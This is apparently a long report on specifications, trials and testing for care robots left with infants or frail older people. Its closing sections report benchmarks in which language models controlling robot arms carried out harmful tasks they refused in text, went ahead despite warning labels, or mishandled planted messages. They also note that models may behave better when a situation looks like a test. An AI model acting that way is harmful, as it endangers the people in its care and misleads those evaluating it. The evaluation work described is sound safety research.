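Some parents become more watchful. In *‘I Didn't Even Associate the Two Together at All’*, parents of children with epilepsy describe keeping the camera and alarm on all night and still listening for seizures. One parent said they "never properly switch off". A mother in *Mothers discourses on baby monitors* complained that her monitor kept waking her and her husband because their 16-month-old babbled at night. Anxious people may be more likely to buy a monitor, which would make it hard to tell what effect the monitor itself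 has.

Many parents find monitors reassuring. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, 94% of parents in Owlet's survey reported sleeping better, although Noone and colleagues put the highest figure from company-linked studies at 84%. *The quantified baby*, an analysis of 11,262 Amazon reviews of 48 products, found a similar benefit when the devices worked well, but they often worked badly, and then parents reported more stress and children slept worse.

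Better sleep benefits exhausted parents, though it may come from checking less often. A baby in a safe cot probably loses little protection when a parent stops getting up every hour to look, but loses a great deal when the parent goes out because the monitor is on.

The strongest evidence for complacency comes from outside the home. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), drawing largely on experiments with simulated flying and process control. They found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. The lapse happens because attention moves to whatever seems to need it, not because people are lazy. A daughter at work faces the same conditions when the robot looking after her parent has made no mistakes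 for six months.

Even so, the daughter may stay alert for longer than someone watching gauges in an experiment, because she fears for her mother or father. A reliable robot would probably reduce checking in many families, but nobody knows by how much. A maker could find out cheaply by counting, with the older person's consent, the daughter's calls and visits in the month before the robot arrives and in every month afterwards.

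### A hundred false alarms for every real one

Suppose a robot detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when nothing is wrong. That sounds excellent. If there is one real emergency in every 10,000 checks, a million checks will turn out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Nothing wrong | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

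Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%.

In the elder case, the robot has to confirm where the person is at least every 20 minutes, or 24 times a day and 120 times a week. The daughter would get a false alarm a little more than once a week and a real one about every 19 months, so roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one. If the robot checked a baby every ten seconds, the parent would get five false alarms in 90 minutes.

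This is close to what happened with some real monitors. *Home documented monitoring of cardiorespiratory pattern* followed 88 healthy babies at home, and none of the alarms was real. Loose wires caused 83% of them, and false readings of breathing or heart rate caused the rest. Contemporary Pediatrics cites a median of ten alarms a night for babies with prescribed oxygen monitors, who are more likely to have real problems. University of Utah Health's *Are Wearable Baby Monitors Safe* (2026) warns that false alarms from home devices can cause anxiety and unnecessary trips to hospital.

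Too many alarms also make people slower to respond, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action. The study can't prove that the alarms caused the delay, because busy nurses may have had both more alarms and less time. Still, a daughter alerted during a meeting has more excuses not to respond than a professional on duty.

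Even if the robot detected every emergency, only about 1% of its alarms would still be real. To raise that share to half, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 checks.

A second check before the call can do much the same. Suppose the robot asks "Are you okay?" or uses another sensor, and this second check is also right in 99% of cases. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the calls would be real. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Two cameras that both mistake a coat on the floor for a person are little better than one. A baby can't answer the question, and a slow second check is unsuitable for a choking alarm.

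The specification should therefore limit false alarms per household as well as missed emergencies. A limit of one false urgent call a month would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, and even then only about one call in twenty would be for a real emergency. Less urgent matters can go into a silent daily message.

Remote operators could filter the calls, but they would face the same proportion of false alarms. A service with 3,000 homes like the 84-year-old's would receive about 3,600 false alarms a week and 36 real ones. An operator who has dismissed ninety false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one.

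Fewer false alarms would make the daughter more likely to answer an alarm, but also more likely to assume all is well when the robot is silent. Better accuracy therefore can't replace the measures that keep her checking.

### Caps on absence and required contact

A cap on absence limits how long the robot may work without a capable adult contacting the person. For the baby the cap is zero, because the robot may not babysit at all. For the 84-year-old it might be four hours, so that somebody visits or has a proper conversation with them in the middle of the day.

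No trial supports capping caregivers' absences at four hours or any other figure. The argument for a cap is that it protects the person even when the caregiver has stopped paying attention. It also stops absences from gradually getting longer.

A cap on how long a caregiver can be away should never end the robot's duties to watch, speak and call for help. Some cars switch off driver assistance if the driver repeatedly ignores warnings, and some can slow down and stop by themselves. A robot can't simply stop when it is looking after a baby or a frail older person. If it shut down after four hours while a daughter was stuck in traffic, her parent would be left without help. Once the time runs out, the robot should stop optional chores and look for another adult. If absences keep exceeding the cap, someone from the maker should contact the family and review the arrangement.

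A parent can also get round the cap by leaving a phone at home, and the robot may mistake a visiting child for an adult. The robot should ask for a code or a spoken answer from time to time, although a determined parent will get round that too.

The evidence for required check-ins is somewhat better. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which people took over an automated task for a while and then noticed more of the automation's failures. If the daughter regularly does some of the checking herself, she will probably stay better at it.

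People soon answer routine check-ins without thinking. If an app asks a caregiver "Is everything all right?" at noon each day, she will soon press "Yes" without looking. Train drivers have passed red signals after cancelling a warning in the cab by reflex. The check-in should be a conversation with her parent in which she learns something the robot hasn't told her, such as whether their hip hurts today. When she visits, she should also look for signs of trouble herself, such as a bruise or a fridge full of uneaten lunches.

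One such call a day is probably enough. Hourly calls would become another kind of false alarm, and the 84-year-old might reasonably object to being inspected all day.

### Test alarms and honest displays

A robot can test whether caregivers are reachable before an emergency, much as a test button checks a smoke detector. Once a month, at a random time, it could call an older person's daughter exactly as it would after a fall and record how long she takes to answer. This would reveal problems such as her phone blocking unknown numbers during meetings, or that she changed her number in March.

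Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, partly because screeners who almost never see a weapon become worse at finding one. Parasuraman and Manzey report that, in the laboratory, people who had seen an automated system fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards. Whether this would work with families, and for how long, is unknown.

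The danger is that the daughter will mistake a real call for a test. If the robot announces each test in advance, the test won't show how she responds to a surprise. If it doesn't, she may spend several seconds believing that her parent is on the floor, which is cruel if it happens often. A fair compromise is for her to agree to monthly tests and for the robot to reveal each one as soon as she answers, before she reaches her car. When an alarm is not a test, the robot should say so in its first sentence. Twice a year, the family should rehearse the whole response, including the journey and using the key safe.

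What the robot displays between alarms also matters. The app for the Goldilocks suit shows a green icon for normal breathing, orange for abnormal breathing and red when it detects a pause. A parent who sees green can't tell that the suit performs badly when breaths are shallow. Noone and colleagues warn that this could falsely reassure parents.

A more honest display would give the last thing the robot actually observed and what it can't currently see:

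> The person was last seen at 10:40, sitting in the armchair and talking. They are now in the bathroom with the door closed, where the robot can hear but not see them. The next check is at 11:00.

This is better than "97% safe", which few people could interpret and the maker may be unable to justify. It also lets caregivers tell whether nothing is wrong or nobody is watching. If the robot is charging or has lost its connection, the display must show that first.

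Caregivers stop noticing a display that constantly reports small uncertainties, even if the reports are honest, and an older person's daughter may not open the app for weeks. An accurate display still fails if caregivers can't tell at a glance when the robot last saw the person and what it would miss now, so the maker should test whether they can.

### What the maker may advertise

Warnings in a manual compete with the advertisement that sold the product. Owlet's case shows how slowly a regulator can correct the advertisement.

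In its 2021 warning letter, *Owlet Baby Care, Inc*, the FDA quoted Owlet's promise on its sales pages that the Smart Sock "will immediately notify you that your baby needs your attention". The FDA said that alarms for low oxygen and slow pulse made the sock a medical device, which Owlet was selling without authorisation. It had been telling the company so since 2016. Owlet then took the sock off its website, Kindelan reported that November in *Owlet stops selling baby monitoring smart socks* (2021).

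The pressure led Owlet to put its product through review. Owlet relaunched a sock with the FDA's approval in June 2023 and received permission for over-the-counter sales that November, according to headlines in Fierce Biotech's *Owlet Baby Care*. But the first product stayed on the website through five years of correspondence. In September 2025 the FDA warned that many of the infant monitors on sale, which came from dozens of companies, still had no authorisation. It added that it has authorised no device to prevent SIDS, and that monitors don't replace adult supervision.

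Companies can also follow the wording of a rule and still give the wrong impression. *Why tech infant monitors don’t really protect your baby from SIDS* found that makers avoid saying outright that their devices reduce the risk of SIDS, but nearly all of their websites mention it. A robot maker could similarly print "not a babysitter" under a film of its robot beside a cot.

Accessories can also extend a product's use beyond its authorised limits. The FDA authorised the SNOO, a motorised bassinet, for babies up to six months old who can't yet roll over. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA sent the maker a warning letter and cautioned parents that it had not evaluated the extra-small and extra-large sleep sacks. A "nursery pack" of new software could similarly extend a robot's use without any change to its hardware.

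The specification should cover slogans, pictures, demonstrations, and what shop assistants and paid reviewers say. It should also include a test of the overall message, such as showing the maker's advertising to 200 parents who don't know the product and asking whether they could leave a baby with the robot during a trip to the pharmacy. If more than a handful say yes, the advertising fails. This won't stop owners from posting videos of the robot rocking a cradle, which may be more persuasive than anything the maker publishes.

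### A second adult, and when nobody answers

A second adult on call is the most useful of these measures, because that person can physically help. The hospital that resuscitated two newborns had staff close by. A neighbour who is home on weekdays might be near enough to pass the time test for choking.

The second adult also makes it more likely that somebody answers. If the daughter picks up nine times in ten and the neighbour eight times in ten, at least one should answer 98% of the time. This assumes that their missed calls are unrelated, which is too optimistic, because a network fault can cut off both phones and both people may be away at Christmas.

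Two people can also each assume the other has gone, so the robot should ask whoever answers to say "I'm going". It should then tell the other person and keep calling until someone arrives. The neighbour needs a key, first-aid training and a realistic idea of what they can do. In ten of the falls Fleming and Brayne recorded, someone was already with the person but took five minutes to an hour to get them up.

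At some point, no caregiver will answer the robot. This shouldn't delay help in an emergency, because the robot calls the emergency services directly. It is harder to decide what the robot should do when nothing has gone wrong yet. The times below are proposals.

| Time without an answer | The daughter misses her check-in and her parent is well | The robot is alone with the baby |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Ring the daughter | Call out loudly in case the parent is in the shower, and ring the parent |
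| 1 minute | Leave a message | Ring every other named adult |
| 5 minutes | Carry on as normal | Call the emergency services and say that a baby has no reachable adult |
| 30 minutes | Ask the older person whether they would like the neighbour to call in | Stay on the line until an adult is in the room |
| 2 hours | Ring the neighbour, and have an operator keep trying the daughter | As above |

The columns differ because the 84-year-old can say whether they need anyone. If they are content and have had their lunch, sending a police officer to the door would do more harm than good. A ten-month-old can't say whether they need help and could choke at any moment, so it is an emergency as soon as no adult can be reached.

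Some parents will think five minutes far too short, and the police will visit a few who had only gone to put the bins out and left their phone in the car. Having the robot call out first should prevent most of these mistakes. Other parents will switch the robot off before they leave so that it can't report them. That removes an alarm, but at least these parents can no longer believe that the robot is looking after the baby.

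## Learning from trials of care robots

The time and alarm limits proposed so far are untested, and only a trial with a real robot and real people can show whether a robot can keep to them. Researchers have run a few such trials with older people, including some who lived alone, but have done much less with babies.

### Hobbit in eighteen homes

In 2015 researchers lent a wheeled robot called Hobbit to 18 people aged 75 to 90 in Austria, Sweden and Greece. All of them lived alone and had fallen in the previous two years or worried about falling, so the trial is fairly close to leaving a robot with a frail older person. Each person had the robot for about three weeks, for a total of 371 days across all participants. No researcher stayed in the home, because an observer might have influenced the users (Bajones, 2023, *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*), but users could ring a support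 line at any hour.

Hobbit could detect a fall, call for help, give reminders, lead exercises and pick things up from the floor with its one arm. The robots were in use on 268 days, and the table shows how many of those days each of four functions worked.

| Function | Worked fully | Worked partly | Didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency function | 155 | 82 | 31 |
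| Reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

Bajones's own summary counts a day on which a function partly worked as half a working day, which gives the emergency function a score of about 73%. That is too generous for care, because a fall detector that works for part of the day may not be working when the person falls. Without the half credit, the score is 58%.

The Hobbit robots raised 555 emergency alerts themselves, and users triggered another 94, but no real emergency happened in any of the homes. We therefore can't tell from the trial how many real emergencies the robots would have missed. They raised about two false alerts per day of use, and even one false urgent call a month may be too many for a busy daughter. Some of these alerts came during the exercise programme, when the robot mistook people's arm movements for the emergency gesture.

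People's opinions of the robot were a poor guide to how well it worked. Half of the 12 people who used the reminders said the reminders worked well, although they were fully working on only 18 days. Bajones notes that older people tend to praise a prototype to its developers and blame themselves when it fails. A maker who offers satisfaction scores as evidence of safety should also have to provide the robot's logs.

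All the users said that Hobbit did not make them feel safer at home, and one pointed out that someone lying on the floor couldn't reach its red SOS button. Vincze and Bajones report in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that users accepted navigation that succeeded 98% of the time. The only person who stopped the trial early did so after the robot had twice left its charging station for no apparent reason. A specification can prevent some of this alarm by requiring the robot to say where it is going, and why, before it moves.

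Hobbit's cameras and software are now more than ten years old, and a current robot would probably pick up objects far more reliably. But the researchers also made the test easier by taking up carpets, removing cables, putting ramps over thresholds, and excluding homes with stairs or free-roaming pets. A robot delivered to a home that nobody has prepared will have to cope with all of these obstacles.

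### Pepper and PARO in care homes

Trials in care homes have mostly measured whether a robot makes people feel better. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 m tall that talks, plays music and makes video calls. Thirty-three residents of nine homes in England and Japan completed the trial. Twelve had a Pepper whose conversation was adapted to their culture, eleven had one with more limited software, and ten had no robot. Those with a robot could use it for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks.

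On a 100-point scale of emotional wellbeing, the group with the adapted robot rose from 83 to 89, while the group without a robot fell from 83 to 68. The difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from the decline among the ten people without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed. Emotional wellbeing was also the only one of 12 outcomes on which these two groups differed significantly, and with that many comparisons, one may well differ by chance. The robots had no significant effect on loneliness or physical health.

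For safety, the researchers kept Pepper in one place, where it could only swivel to face the resident. They watched and listened from nearby throughout, ready to step in. They also left out reminders to take medicine because of ethical concerns. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the trial provides no evidence about what happens when a robot moves about near a frail person with nobody watching.

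*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The robot, PARO, looks like a furry baby seal, weighs about as much as a human newborn, and moves its flippers and makes sounds in response to people. Three times a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave a PARO to each person in one group, left, and came back 15 minutes later. A second group got a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and a third got only their usual care.

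The working PARO robotic seal held residents' attention better than the switched-off one. On video, residents with the working seal showed slightly more pleasure and slightly less agitation than those in usual care, although staff who rated agitation saw no difference. The working and switched-off seals did not differ clearly in their effects on mood or agitation, so having something soft to hold may account for much of the benefit. Residents with the working seal also showed slightly more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five. This may be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons, but researchers should check for it in the next trial.

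The best idea in these trials was to compare the robotic seal with the same seal switched off. A maker who claims that a $20,000 humanoid comforts people should have to compare it with something much cheaper.

### QRIO among toddlers

*Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) describes a 2005 trial of QRIO, a 58 cm humanoid robot, in a nursery classroom in San Diego. The trial had 45 sessions over five months, averaging 50 minutes each. The children in the published study were 18 to 24 months old, although the University of Tsukuba's page on the wider project gives the range as 10 to 24 months. Teachers were present, the children could leave for another play area, and a human operator sent the robot a suggestion about every two minutes.

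Sharkey and Sharkey used this study as evidence that children bond with robots, but it also raises some safety concerns. QRIO, which was the size of a toddler, sometimes fell over. Early on, this made some children cry. A month later they were more likely to help it stand by pushing its back or pulling its hand, sometimes after a teacher had asked them not to. If a child learns to help a 30 kg robot in this way, the child may be underneath when it falls again.

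The operator was also too slow for the children. When he told QRIO to wave at a child, the child had often left by the time the robot's hand moved. The interaction improved after the researchers made QRIO giggle as soon as someone touched its head. It got worse when they had QRIO repeat the same song and dance 20 times in a row, because the children lost interest.

Tanaka and colleagues wanted a robot that children would play with, so they treated this loss of interest as a failure, but it would be desirable for a robot doing housework near a baby. A robot that giggles when touched encourages the baby to touch it again, so a specification could require the robot to be as dull as possible whenever it is within a baby's reach.

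Most other research on robots with very young children is about psychology rather than care. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of children aged 2 to 35 months. Researchers ran 24 of them in laboratories, mostly with robots that performed preset actions, to study questions such as whether a child follows a robot's gaze. Only seven studies included babies under a year old. Observing whether a baby follows a robot's gaze for a few minutes in a laboratory provides little evidence about leaving the baby with a robot for 90 minutes at home.

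### Whether robots save work in Japan

Japan has subsidised care robots for over a decade because it is short of care workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey to study their effect in hundreds of nursing homes. It relies on differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidise. If the prefectures are otherwise similar, the extra robots can explain differences in staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could be misleading, because well-run homes may be more likely to buy them.

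By this method, robots made it easier for homes to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The method assumes that the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots. This is plausible but not certain, because prefectures could also spend the same central fund on other improvements to care.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), which followed nursing homes over time, found that homes with robots restrained residents less and had fewer pressure ulcers. Staff also spent more of their effort on tasks that need a "human touch". A Cato Institute research brief on the same study adds that robots that help residents move were associated with more falls. These are only associations, and homes may buy such robots for residents who were already likely to fall, but the finding on falls still matters to anyone who wants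 a robot to steady an 84-year-old with osteoporosis.

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright is pessimistic about care robots after watching staff at a Japanese care home try out PARO, Pepper and a lifting machine called Hug. Staff had to set up, move, clean and watch over the machines. They soon gave up on Hug, because wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with residents.

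Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Eggleston and colleagues counted employees and asked how hard they were to keep, while Wright observed what staff did all day. A home could find it easier to keep its staff and still need more of them, partly to look after the robots. Eggleston and colleagues themselves note that few studies have found that care technology consistently reduces workload.

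Lee and colleagues found that robots freed staff to put more effort into human contact, but Wright saw robots take effort away from it. The type of robot may explain the difference, since a sensor over a bed needs less attention from staff than a machine they must push down a corridor. Japan's official list of care robots includes monitoring systems, some of which cover several beds at once, and Lee and colleagues found that these had the strongest link with employment and retention.

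A general-purpose robot is more like the machine in the corridor, and in the elder case there are no staff to maintain it. The daughter would have to clean it, restart it and move the rug it keeps getting stuck on, probably in the time she now spends talking to her parent.

### Household pilots in 2026

*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a wheeled robot in New Hampshire that helps a couple who couldn't find enough home care. Several times a day, the robot comes out of the hallway to remind Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, to eat, drink and exercise. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, cares for him and is often there when the robot is working. A university laboratory runs the pilot with public funding.

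This is one household, and a news report can't show whether Brian eats more lunches than before. Still, reminding him about lunch is a good example of a suitable task, because his wife can do it if the robot fails, and the robot doesn't need to touch anyone.

A much larger pilot was due to begin in Wuhan in the third quarter of 2026. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that Hubei Giga World Robot planned to lend humanoids to 100 ordinary households free of charge. The robots were advertised for housework, such as cooking, laundry and cleaning the toilet, but some of the more than 2,000 people who wrote in to volunteer also wanted care. One couple, both aged 75, wanted the robot to chat with them and remind them to take their medicine.

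The company also advertises that its robot keeps working when someone deliberately disrupts it. The engineers were probably thinking of disruptions like moved furniture, but an older person pushing the robot's arm away is also a disruption, and in that case the robot should stop. The company plans to collect data to check functions and find faults. Data from a hundred homes could also provide the first good count of how often a humanoid bumps into people, if the company records and publishes these incidents.

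Paying customers, such as those of Weilai Buyuan, could provide even more data, but a customer count does not show how many people tripped over the robot.

### What the trials didn't measure

The table compares how long people spent with the robots in the four trials and who could have stepped in. The hours for Pepper, PARO and QRIO are calculated from the number and length of the sessions.

| Robot | Total time | Who could step in | Could it lift a person? |
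|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbit | 268 days of use | Nobody in the home, support by phone | No |
| Pepper | At most 414 hours | Researchers nearby, watching by video | No |
| PARO | About 890 hours | Care staff in the building | No |
| QRIO | About 37 hours | Teachers in the classroom | No |

None of these trials left a baby, or an adult who depends on others for care, alone with a robot that could lift or hold them. The people with dementia were left alone with a robot seal, while those left alone with a robot that had an arm could understand the trial and consent to it. Figure's trial in rented homes used a stronger robot, but tested it on chores rather than care.

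Although Hobbit spent the longest with people, the researchers set out to study how well it worked and whether people liked it. A safety case for unsupervised care most needs data on injuries per hour, near misses, missed emergencies and changes in how often relatives visit, but none of the four trials was designed to measure these.

### What a new trial should record

So that injury rates can be calculated, a trial should report the hours the robot was switched on, the hours it was moving and the hours it was within reach of the person. A robot that spends all day on its charger will cause few injuries even if it is unsafe in use. Hobbit was switched off for a total of 75 days, excluding the days when researchers were introducing it.

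Near misses will be more common than injuries, so researchers can learn more from them in a trial, but only if they define in advance what counts as one. Otherwise the robot's maker can decide afterwards that a near miss was a normal manoeuvre. In the elder household, researchers might count every time the robot touches the person unexpectedly, leaves something on the route to the bathroom or puts the walking frame out of reach.

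Missed emergencies are harder to count, because a robot's log can't include a fall that the robot didn't detect. Researchers need a second source, such as a fall sensor on the person's wrist and a short daily interview. Real falls will be rare, so researchers should also stage some by having an actor lie down behind the sofa at unpredictable times.

Supervision can also hide dangerous behaviour. If a researcher catches a baby before the robot's arm hits it, the trial records no injury. The researchers should therefore log every time a person steps in, and have two reviewers who don't work for the robot's maker judge from the video what would have happened otherwise. The researchers should also report how often the reviewers disagree.

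The trial should count the daughter's visits and calls before and after the robot arrives, and also record the hours she spends looking after the robot. It should include families who get only a pendant alarm and the same number of visits from researchers, since the attention alone may cheer people up. Promising these families the robot afterwards would reduce the kind of disappointment that may have affected the Pepper trial.

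Finally, the trial should report each function's failures day by day, as Bajones did for Hobbit. Few makers would want to publish a table like that, but Hobbit's table is more useful to a buyer than any of the interviews.

### Consent from people who can't give it

The Hobbit and Pepper trials accepted only people with enough mental capacity to take part. The Pepper researchers turned away 12 residents who had already passed screening, mainly because they seemed to have memory problems. Excluding these residents protected them during the trial, but if every trial does the same, makers will sell robots to people with dementia based on evidence from people without it.

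In their trial of a robotic toy seal, Moyle and colleagues found a reasonable way to include people who could not give written consent. Participants who could give it did so, and a relative consented for the others. Before each session, the research assistant also asked the participant for verbal agreement. A robot that moves around the home carries more risk than a toy seal, so its trial needs further protections for participants.

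In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets conditions for research with adults who can't consent. The research must concern their condition, and researchers must show that a study of people who can consent wouldn't be as effective. Researchers must also consult someone who knows the participant, and withdraw any participant who seems to object. In a robot trial, turning away from the robot, hiding from it or unplugging it should count as objecting.

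The 84-year-old can probably decide whether to take part in a trial. Before it starts, the researchers should ask what should happen if the dementia gets worse during the study. The daughter can advise the researchers, but she stands to gain free time, so someone with no stake in the result should confirm that her parent is willing.

Even with a parent's permission, the US rules for federally funded research normally let an ethics board approve a study that puts a child at more than minimal risk only if the child may benefit directly, or if the extra risk is minor and the study concerns a condition the child has. A healthy baby has no condition for a robot to treat, and robot babysitting is mainly a convenience for the parent. A trial would therefore have to keep the risk close to that of an ordinary day, with an adult always within arm's reach, a robot that can't fall on the baby, and an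 independent monitor who can stop the study.

No ethics board should let researchers leave a baby alone with a robot to test it. That would make the ban on babysitting hard to lift, because nobody could collect direct evidence that the robot is safe. Makers of car seats have a similar problem and use crash dummies. Supervised sessions and infant mannequins could at least show whether a robot fails when an adult is there to help, and a robot that does is clearly unfit to be left alone with a baby.

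These rules may not cover a company's pilot at all, because the US ones apply mainly to federally funded research or to products such as medical devices. Hubei Giga World Robot says it will collect data with users' informed consent. But the person who signs up may be a tired mother of two who also looks after her parents, like one of the volunteers in Wuhan. Her parents should be asked separately for their consent, and an independent ethics committee should review the pilot before the robot is delivered.

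## Testing against the specification and releasing in stages

The maker should use cheap, harmless tests to find as many faults as possible, such as a tendency to drop things, before testing the robot with people or placing it in a home with a baby or a frail adult.

| Stage | What the testers do | What a clean result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Describe situations to the AI model and compare its answers with the specification | A model that doesn't know the rules | Whether it follows them when it moves an arm |
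| Simulation | Run the software through thousands of simulated days | Clashes and unsafe movements that the simulator can represent | Poor light, soft bodies and real people |
| Dummies in a mock home | Put the real robot in a furnished flat with mannequins and actors | Most breaches of the physical limits | Anything nobody thought to stage |
| Supervised homes | Let it work in real households with a capable adult within reach | Problems that turn up every few months | Rare harm, and what changes when the adult leaves |
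| Short absences | Leave the older person with the robot for minutes, then hours | Frequent harm in the real conditions of use | Rare harm |

Failing a stage is more conclusive than passing one. If a robot's model would put a blanket in a cot, there is no need to test the robot in the mock home, but a right answer only justifies moving on to the next test.

A household with an infant never reaches the last stage, because the robot may work near the baby only while an adult is nearby. Testers can still use a mannequin to check that the robot refuses to babysit and that it rings the parent when every adult has left.

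### Refusing in text, complying with an arm

A model's answers to written tests are a poor guide to how it will behave when controlling a robot. These tests are popular because a model can answer thousands of questions overnight.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful instructions. One was to use a knife on a baby doll. The other four sounded like chores, but the objects on the table created risks such as fire or poisonous fumes. The researchers kept the models and tasks the same and changed only how the models responded, from writing text to moving a two-armed robot.

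| How the model responded | Share refused |
|---|---|
| In text, to a user asking for instructions | 73% |
| In text, after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| By writing code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| By moving a simulated robot's grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| By moving a simulated robot's joints | 19% |
| By moving a real robot's grippers (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |
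| By moving a real robot's joints (three models, 252 trials) | 41% |

The three models in the last row refused 31% of the time in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but never refused when it was controlling the real robot.

The list of objects made no difference, so missing information can't explain the drop. Sun and colleagues read the transcripts and found several causes. Two models took the doll for some kind of bag. Claude Fable 5.1 read the warning labels on two containers in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those 21. The most worrying detail for care is that only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task. The models seem to look for danger once, at the start, but a baby may well crawl in halfway through.

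The chore-like instructions resemble real household accidents, in which somebody makes an ordinary request and one object makes it dangerous. The results are therefore relevant even if a maker objects that a doll isn't a baby and that no family will ask for such a thing. With gripper control, the real robots refused three of these four instructions only 8 times in 374 trials. The study used one wording per task, and models may behave better than usual when a situation looks like a test, so refusals at home could be even rarer.

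In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six models four of the same instructions, 20 times each. Four models refused to attack the doll in most trials, and none refused any other instruction more than 5% of the time. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the two teams overlap and used the same type of robot. The paper's more useful contribution is software that tests each additional model in three to eight hours, which is short enough for a maker to repeat such a test after an update.

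The specification should therefore require a test on the real robot for every prohibition, however well the model answers in writing.

### Where simulation misleads

Simulation predicted those refusals well, at least when the models controlled the grippers. It did much worse at predicting how robots behave near people.

RoboRisk, the benchmark in *LEASH*, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real robot arm. In some tasks the instruction itself is harmful. In others the robot has to plan a safer route, react when a pet jumps into the laundry basket, ignore a planted message or remember what the user told it earlier. A run counts as harmful if the robot causes or risks harm, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

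Without added safeguards, the five models tested on the real arm each produced between 2 and 10 harmful runs out of 13. One model put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy. In simulation, another put several pills into a cup when the user could take only one. This supports keeping robots away from medicines.

In simulated scenes, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined to handle a blade near a person. On the real robot, neither model handled one safely, and in many trials the robot never started moving. Stalling is the safer mistake with a knife, but a robot that stalls with someone's walking frame leaves them stranded, and the simulated tests would not have shown that it might stall.

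The same researchers built a safety layer in which a separate, faster model uses the camera images to approve the task, each action, and each release or pouring movement before it happens. With this layer, four of the five models caused no harm on the real arm. This is promising, but after 13 clean runs the true harm rate could still be as high as about 21%. For two of the models in simulation, the layer lengthened the average run by less than 2%, so makers have little excuse for leaving out an independent check.

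Testers should also check whether the robot behaved safely, even when it finished the job. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simulated robots succeeded at over 90% of their tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of episodes.

Simulators can also be too pessimistic. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's planning model scored 42.9% when directing a simulated robot and 60.0% with a real one. Video generators may widen the range of scenes, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes them as suitable for every kind of robot evaluation, but generated scenes of a choking baby may still be inaccurate.

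### Google DeepMind's danger tests

ASIMOV-2.0 comes closer to the accidents that happen in care because much of it is based on US emergency-department reports (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in their mouth. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images that test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body.

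On average, the three strongest models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. On video, GPT-5 scored 40 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent the injury was within half a second of people's judgement in 56% of the videos. In the image test, every model broke the robot's stated limits at least 38.6% of the time.

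Those models date from September 2025, and newer ones are better. Utomo cites Google DeepMind's scores for its July 2026 model, which were 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% for noticing people within a metre, up from 47.2% and 51.1% for the previous version, released that April. But if a baby crawled up to the newer model's robot 40 times in a morning, and each approach counted as one test, the robot would still fail to notice the baby about three times.

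With that model, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model that directs the robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it covers four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's limits
- stopping for a hardware fault or a person who is too close
- withholding jobs that the action model probably can't do
- asking for human help when the instruction or the scene is unclear

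All four belong in a care specification, but the launch announcement gave no scores for them. *ARC* (2026) calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model and doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what that robot may do in a particular place.

### Babies and frail adults in the mock home

None of these tests includes anyone like the two people in our cases. The doll doesn't crawl, cry or grab the gripper. In RoboRisk's knife tasks, the person can hold out a steady hand. The robot arms in both studies work at a table, so they can't topple onto anyone or leave a basket on the route to the bathroom. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's runs averaged about four minutes, whereas the elder case covers eight hours a day. Harm that develops slowly, such as an 84-year-old drinking too little for a week, is also missing from emergency-department reports.

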